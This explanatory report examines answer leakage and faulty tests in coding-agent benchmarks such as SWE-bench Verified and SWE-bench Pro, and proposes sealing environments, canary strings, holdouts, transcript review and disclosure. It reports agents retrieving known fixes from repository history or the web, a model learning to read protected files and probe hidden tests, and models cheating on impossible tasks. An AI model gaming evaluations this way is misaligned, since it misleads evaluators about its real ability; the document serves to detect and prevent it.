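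Another proposal is for builders to record who wrote each fix, including the name and version of any agent, so that researchers can later check whether models do better on their own fixes. If the commit has no signature, the author would be recorded as "unknown" rather than "human".

The last part of the record is a list of the web addresses where the fix appears. Maintainers can block those addresses during tests and search transcripts for visits to them, and model developers can filter them out of training data. Listing one address per task is not enough, because the fix may also appear in copies of the repository. *AgentSeal*, an audit of how much of SWE-bench Pro is publicly available, found copies of some repositories in forks, mirrors, course projects and generated datasets, while other repositories looked much cleaner. It also found 148 cases in which the original pull request displayed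 hidden test code, though these findings don't prove that a model used the material.

A complete list of addresses also shows where to find the answers, so it shouldn't be part of the public download. In a December 2025 post on cheating in agent evaluations, CAISI suggests sharing solution information only on request, or otherwise protecting it from automated downloading.

### Testing whether the answer is within reach

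Careful evaluators routinely seal the environment. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes runs with no network access and no history from after the original issue. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline.

A solution can be left in a benchmark's environment without anyone noticing. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, CAISI discovered that agents had found a solution in a configuration file that should not have contained it. Maintainers could look for such mistakes before release by giving a strong agent the gold patch and telling it to search the environment for copies. That agent should find them faster than one trying to fix the bug. This test is a proposal, and an unsuccessful search wouldn't prove that there are none.

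If a benchmark allows web access, its maintainers should also check what a search returns. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran 40 queries about 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For 35 queries, a page linked to the task appeared in the top ten results. Seven queries led directly to the solution and 23 to part of it. These results come from one search service on one day, so maintainers would need to repeat the test from time to time.

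Yang and colleagues also propose a rule for recording such checks. They rate each leakage route as open, partial, closed or unknown, and call it closed only if they have complete evidence that nothing can get through. They applied the rule to nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents. For each set-up, they rated three routes: training data, retrieval during the test, and the harness, which can leak by putting answers into the prompt. None of the 27 ratings was "closed", although they confirmed leaks in only four set-ups, all through the harness.

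A rule this strict is of little use for ranking benchmarks, because it makes almost all of them look suspect. For example, training data was rated "partial" for all nine set-ups because nobody had established which tasks predated the models' cutoffs. The rule works better as a checklist before release, when the maintainer can still find the missing evidence. A second person should rate the routes independently, because two of the researchers initially agreed on only 90 of 117 judgements.

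The documentation should also specify what access the agent is meant to have. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a configuration, so CAISI discovered the difference from transcripts the others had posted.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that a benchmark's builder puts in every file. Companies can search their training data for it and discard any document that contains it. This is an established precaution. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended strict filtering for canary strings, along with password-protected downloads.

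The string can also reveal whether a company used the files anyway. A tester compares the probability that the model assigns to the canary with the probabilities it assigns to N new random strings of the same form. If r of those are at least as probable as the canary, then

p = (r + 1)/(N + 1)

is the probability that a model that had never seen the canary would rank it that high. With 999 random strings and none as probable as the canary, p is 0.001. If the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the tester can give the model the first half of the string and ask for the rest.

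Canary strings protect mainly against accidental leakage, because they work only if developers choose to filter out documents that contain them. A company that wants the tasks can delete the string and train on the rest, and people who copy a task into a blog post will probably leave the string out.

Canary strings have a more serious weakness in benchmarks built from public repositories, because the string is in the benchmark's files but not in the original pull requests, the projects' code or their release notes. A model could have learned every fix from those sources without being trained on the string. It could also reproduce the string after training on an article that quotes it, without having been trained on any of the tasks.

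A proposed refinement is to use different strings for different parts of the benchmark, such as one for the public tasks, another for the holdout and a third for published transcripts. If a model recognised only the string from the transcripts, those would be the likely source of the leak.

### Holdouts and private tasks

Another established precaution is to keep some tasks private, as SWE-bench Pro does with its 858 held-out tasks. If a company has trained a model on the public tasks, the model should do better on them than on similar private ones. The comparison works best if the builders make all the tasks in the same way and then assign them to the two sets at random within each project.

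When the held-out tasks also come from public repositories, their problem statements and test lists are hidden, but their fixes are still public. Comparing scores on the public and held-out tasks can then reveal whether a model was trained on a copy of the benchmark, but not whether it was trained on the repositories, which would raise both scores. Only tasks from private code, such as the 276 from startups in SWE-bench Pro, can reveal both kinds of training.

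Private code may also be harder to work with. In results published by Scale AI, Deng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the startups' tasks, and they attribute the difference to difficulty. With so few private tasks, the 4.9-point gap has a margin of error of about 5.4 points, so it could also be chance. A maintainer should measure the gap for several models when the benchmark comes out. If a later model has a much larger gap, it would be worth checking for leakage.

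Outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes, an objection raised in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). For example, OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro covered only the 731 public tasks, so it doesn't show how many of the private ones are broken.

A neutral organisation could hold the tasks and inspect them for everyone. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026) describes a US programme that tests models on data their developers can't access. The programme began in July with models that process images and text, in fields such as genomics, and doesn't cover coding yet.

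Private tasks also stop being fully private when they are used to test a commercial model, because the harness has to send the problem statement and parts of the code to the company that runs the model. A contract can forbid the company from keeping them, but the maintainer usually can't verify that it complied. For open-weight models, the maintainer can avoid this by running the model on its own computers.

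For commercial models, a maintainer could divide the holdout into portions and use a new one for each major release, treating the used portions as exposed. Testing on fewer tasks makes the measured pass rate less precise. A fifth of SWE-bench Pro's holdout is about 170 tasks, which gives a pass rate near 50% a margin of error of 7.5 points.

Al-Lawati and colleagues instead propose publishing each question only as the numbers a model computes internally when it reads the text. Other models could use a translated version of these numbers to answer the question, but nobody could train on the original wording. The idea doesn't suit repository tasks well, because a coding agent has to open files and run tests, and the fixes are already public as ordinary text.

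### What to run when a new model comes out

At each major release, the maintainer should run three sets of tasks in the same harness. A fixed set of older tasks allows comparison with past results. A fresh set contains only fixes that became public after the model's training cutoff. The third set, the holdout, helps show whether the benchmark's own files have leaked. The maintainer should also rerun at least one earlier model at the same time, because changes to the harness can change scores. Rolling benchmarks and holdouts already cover parts of this plan, but the full combination is a proposal.

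Fresh tasks may be easier or harder than old ones, but a maintainer can reduce this problem by matching them. Yang and colleagues paired 199 SWE-bench Verified tasks with fixes from the same projects that were not in SWE-bench. The two fixes in a pair were merged within a year of each other, and they differed by at most one in the number of files changed and by at most 200 words in the length of the issue text. The models had to name a file that the fix changed, so the researchers dropped every pair in which either issue revealed such a file. They also dropped a pair in which both fixes addressed the same bug.

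Only 100 pairs were left. With three guesses per task, GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 64% and 57%. Leakage would produce differences in this direction, but the 95% intervals run from −3 to 23 points for GPT-4.1 and from −7 to 21 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so neither difference is good evidence of it. A maintainer could match old tasks with post-cutoff fixes in the same way, but should expect to lose many pairs and will need to start with far more than 199.

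### Reviewing transcripts for retrieved answers

Transcript review is becoming established practice, and it is worth repeating for every model because behaviour can change quickly. CAISI searched its 2025 SWE-bench Verified logs from five models with internet access. It found that OpenAI's o3 had solved the task by reading a newer version of the code in two of 498 attempts, and it found no such cases among the other four models. CAISI summarises this as at least 0.1% of all the logs. In Cursor's 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, the figure was 63% of passing attempts. The benchmarks and set-ups differ, so the two results don't establish a clear trend, but the 2025 result would have been a very poor predictor of the later model's behaviour.

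People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so CAISI has AI models review them first. The first versions of these reviewers flagged too much, such as every internet search, and CAISI had people check the flags and refine the rules. Several models review each transcript independently, and during development their disagreements helped CAISI find unclear rules. The reviewers do better when given the intended solution and examples of what they should and shouldn't flag.

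CAISI tells its reviewers whether the attempt passed, because the reviewers had trouble working this out themselves. Cursor hid the result from its auditor. Knowing the result could bias a reviewer's judgement of whether the agent retrieved the fix, but the reviewer needs it to judge whether the retrieval changed the score. A maintainer could ask these two questions separately and reveal the result only for the second.

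In *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in long conversations, an audit agent checks each run against 13 items, including hidden tests that reached the agent and fixes taken from the web or the repository's history. A flagged run's score is untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the verdict, since the harness may have blocked the attempt. Keeping the audit rules up to date takes about one person-day per batch of runs.

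Automated reviewers make mistakes in both directions. Checking the flagged transcripts by hand removes the false alarms but doesn't show how many cases the reviewer missed. For that, somebody has to read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. If 100 of these contain no retrieved answers, the reviewer has probably missed retrieval in no more than about 3% of the unflagged transcripts. (If the true share were 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no cases only 5% of the time.)

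### Probing for recall

Transcript review will miss most training leakage, since a model that remembers a fix can write it without looking it up. Maintainers therefore also need to test whether models recall fixes, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified. Some laboratories already run such checks, but there is no standard method.

The software that scores the answers needs testing before anyone relies on it. Yang and colleagues asked their two models to reproduce key lines from fixes and scored the answers by exact match. They tested the scorer by comparing answers with fixes for the wrong tasks, and by having two people label a sample. In that sample, the scorer flagged two matches with the correct fix for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which the labellers judged to be false alarms. Yang and colleagues also couldn't establish that the scorer would detect real recall in either model, so they drew no conclusion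 about memorisation.

One proposal is to estimate the false alarm rate by running the same probe on fixes from after the training cutoff, which the model shouldn't remember. Another is to stop scoring tasks whose hidden tests unfairly require a name that the problem statement leaves out, but keep running them. A model that passes many more of these tasks than other models of similar strength may remember the fixes, or may have found them during the test.

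Deliberately impossible tasks work in a similar way, because a pass reveals cheating. NIST, the institute that houses CAISI, describes a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

### Choosing a response

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists reasons to retire a benchmark, including scores close to the maximum, a high error rate and assumptions that no longer hold. These are flexible guidelines without thresholds, so maintainers have to set their own. They should publish them before the results arrive, since it is tempting to excuse a bad result for a popular benchmark or an important customer. The triggers in the table are proposals.

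| Result | Other possible causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A model's lead on old tasks over fresh ones exceeds other models' by more than the margin of error | Recency, differences in difficulty | Investigate with recall probes and transcript review |
| A retrieved fix changed the verdict on any task | Reviewer error | Check by hand, close the route, rerun and publish a corrected score |
| A model reproduces details of a fix that it could not have guessed | Retrieval, if the probe allowed web access | Publish a second score without the task and replace it |
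| The gap between public tasks and holdout is much larger than for earlier models | Chance, uneven difficulty | Investigate, then replace the public tasks if the gap persists |
| Tests reject correct fixes or accept wrong ones | None related to leakage | Repair or remove the task and recalculate every score |
| Too few sound, unexposed tasks remain to separate the leading models | Models may have reached the maximum through skill | Retire the benchmark |

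To correct a score, the maintainer should rerun the model if possible. CAISI suggests discarding attempts that broke the rules, or marking them as failures if rule-breaking is common. Marking them as failures removes the reward for cheating, but it can badly underestimate the model's ability. If Cursor had counted every pass where Opus 4.8 retrieved the solution as a failure, the model would have scored about 32%, compared with 73.0% in the sealed rerun.

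Each model's score also needs its own correction. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a blog post about a hardened version of SWE-bench Pro, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score changed by less than one point when the shortcuts were closed. By contrast, the post reports that GLM-5.2 had learned in training to read protected files and probe hidden tests, and that it still did so on the original benchmark after its developer, Z.ai, added filters to suppress the behaviour. Deducting the same number of points from both models would unfairly penalise DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

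Al-Lawati and colleagues object to benchmarks that keep changing because replacing tasks makes it harder to follow progress over time. A maintainer can reduce this problem by numbering the versions and running several models on both the old version and the new one. If all the models score four points lower on the new version, the new tasks are probably harder.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

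OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026 because of both leakage and faulty tests. Warning signs of both problems had appeared in 2025. One sign of leakage was a report that agents were reading future commits. CAISI also described this behavior in December 2025, along with its own finding that o3 had looked up newer code.

The other early sign was a group of unsolved tasks, which had nothing to do with leakage. In 2025, Brand and Denain at Epoch AI identified 85 tasks, or 17% of SWE-bench Verified, that none of the top five submissions had solved, and they found some faulty tasks when they inspected the dataset. OpenAI's audit later found serious flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the benchmark had little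 room left to measure progress even if nothing had leaked.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro because its recall probes had found less leakage there. That was a reasonable argument about training leakage, but it didn't show that the tasks were sound. OpenAI's post recommending it reports no audit of SWE-bench Pro's tests, although faulty tests were half of the post's case against SWE-bench Verified and both benchmarks take their tests from real projects.

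Signs of leakage in SWE-bench Pro appeared within months. By April 2026, CAIS had published transcripts of agents finding fixes through the repository history and the network. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 that month, it noted that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation on the benchmark, but it reported the score anyway, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. In May, VentureBeat reported that an audit by the company Datacurve had found that SWE-bench Pro's images included the full repository history and that Claude models had been reading the answers there. Datacurve promotes its own benchmark, DeepSWE, but CAIS had already found the same flaw.

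None of these warnings was the reason OpenAI gave for withdrawing its recommendation in July. It gave four kinds of fault, and none of them is leakage:

- tests that demand unstated implementation details;
- prompts that leave out requirements;
- tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix;
- prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI first used an automatic filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents with a human reviewer then classed 200 of these as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Software engineers, five per task, classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The estimate of about 30% lies between these figures and may be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

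The faults were there when Scale AI published the tasks, so OpenAI could have found them before recommending the benchmark. Reviewing 100 random tasks would have been enough to reveal the problem. If 30% of the whole set is broken, such a sample would usually contain between 21 and 39 broken tasks.

By the July audit, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That rise alone should have been a warning. Apart from weak tests, which make a task easier to pass, 23% to 25% of the tasks had a fault that should make a correct solution fail, depending on whether one uses the agents' labels or the engineers'. If those tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 77%, so the best model must have passed some of them. OpenAI doesn't examine whether the model guessed what the tests required, remembered the fix or looked it up, or whether some of the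 labels are wrong.

Run-time leakage in SWE-bench Pro called for sealing the environment and correcting the scores, as CAIS and Cursor did, while the broken tasks called for repair or removal. Removing them would have left roughly 480 to 530 public tasks. OpenAI instead withdrew its recommendation and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. As Ganhotra notes, it did not publish its labels for individual tasks, so nobody else can use them to recalculate scores on the sound tasks.

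### What a published score should disclose

Ganhotra's proposal is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany every score and report:

- how people reviewed the benchmark, and what they removed;
- which unstated details the tests require;
- what the maintainers did to limit leakage;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

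Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, for example, gave the model's score on Expert-SWE as 73.1%, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It included no results for other companies' models and no information about what the tasks were or how anyone had checked them.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) offers a broader checklist based on a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. The checklist is meant to establish construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For leakage, it includes running detection tests, keeping a holdout set and checking whether the source material is in common training data. It also covers reporting and justifying the number of tasks and giving a margin of error for every main score. Only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical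 tests to compare results. The paper recommends publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for every item skipped.

Neither proposal adequately covers the harness, which can change a coding agent's score by several points. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that companies often publish results with very little information about the harness, prompts and tools. A useful disclosure would also specify the network and history access, the effort setting and the number of runs.

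Cursor's result for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro is among the better documented, but it still has gaps. The table compares what Jain published with these standards.

| Item | Published for Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Score with and without access to known fixes | Yes, 87.1% and 73.0% |
| Restrictions in the sealed run | Yes, a single commit and access only to package registries |
| Transcript review | Results, but no error rate for the auditor |
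| Number of runs and margin of error | No |
| Test for recall from training | No |
| Score without the broken tasks | No |

With 731 tasks, the sealed score has a margin of error of about 3.2 points from the choice of tasks alone. Jain could add that figure without rerunning anything. To calculate a score without the broken tasks, Jain would need OpenAI's labels or a new audit.

Sharing transcripts would let others check much of this. SWE-bench already shares them for leaderboard submissions, which let outsiders look back for the effects of the history flaw. A company with private tasks can't publish everything, but CAISI suggests that it release transcripts for a representative subset, or at least describe the configuration and how it reviewed the runs.
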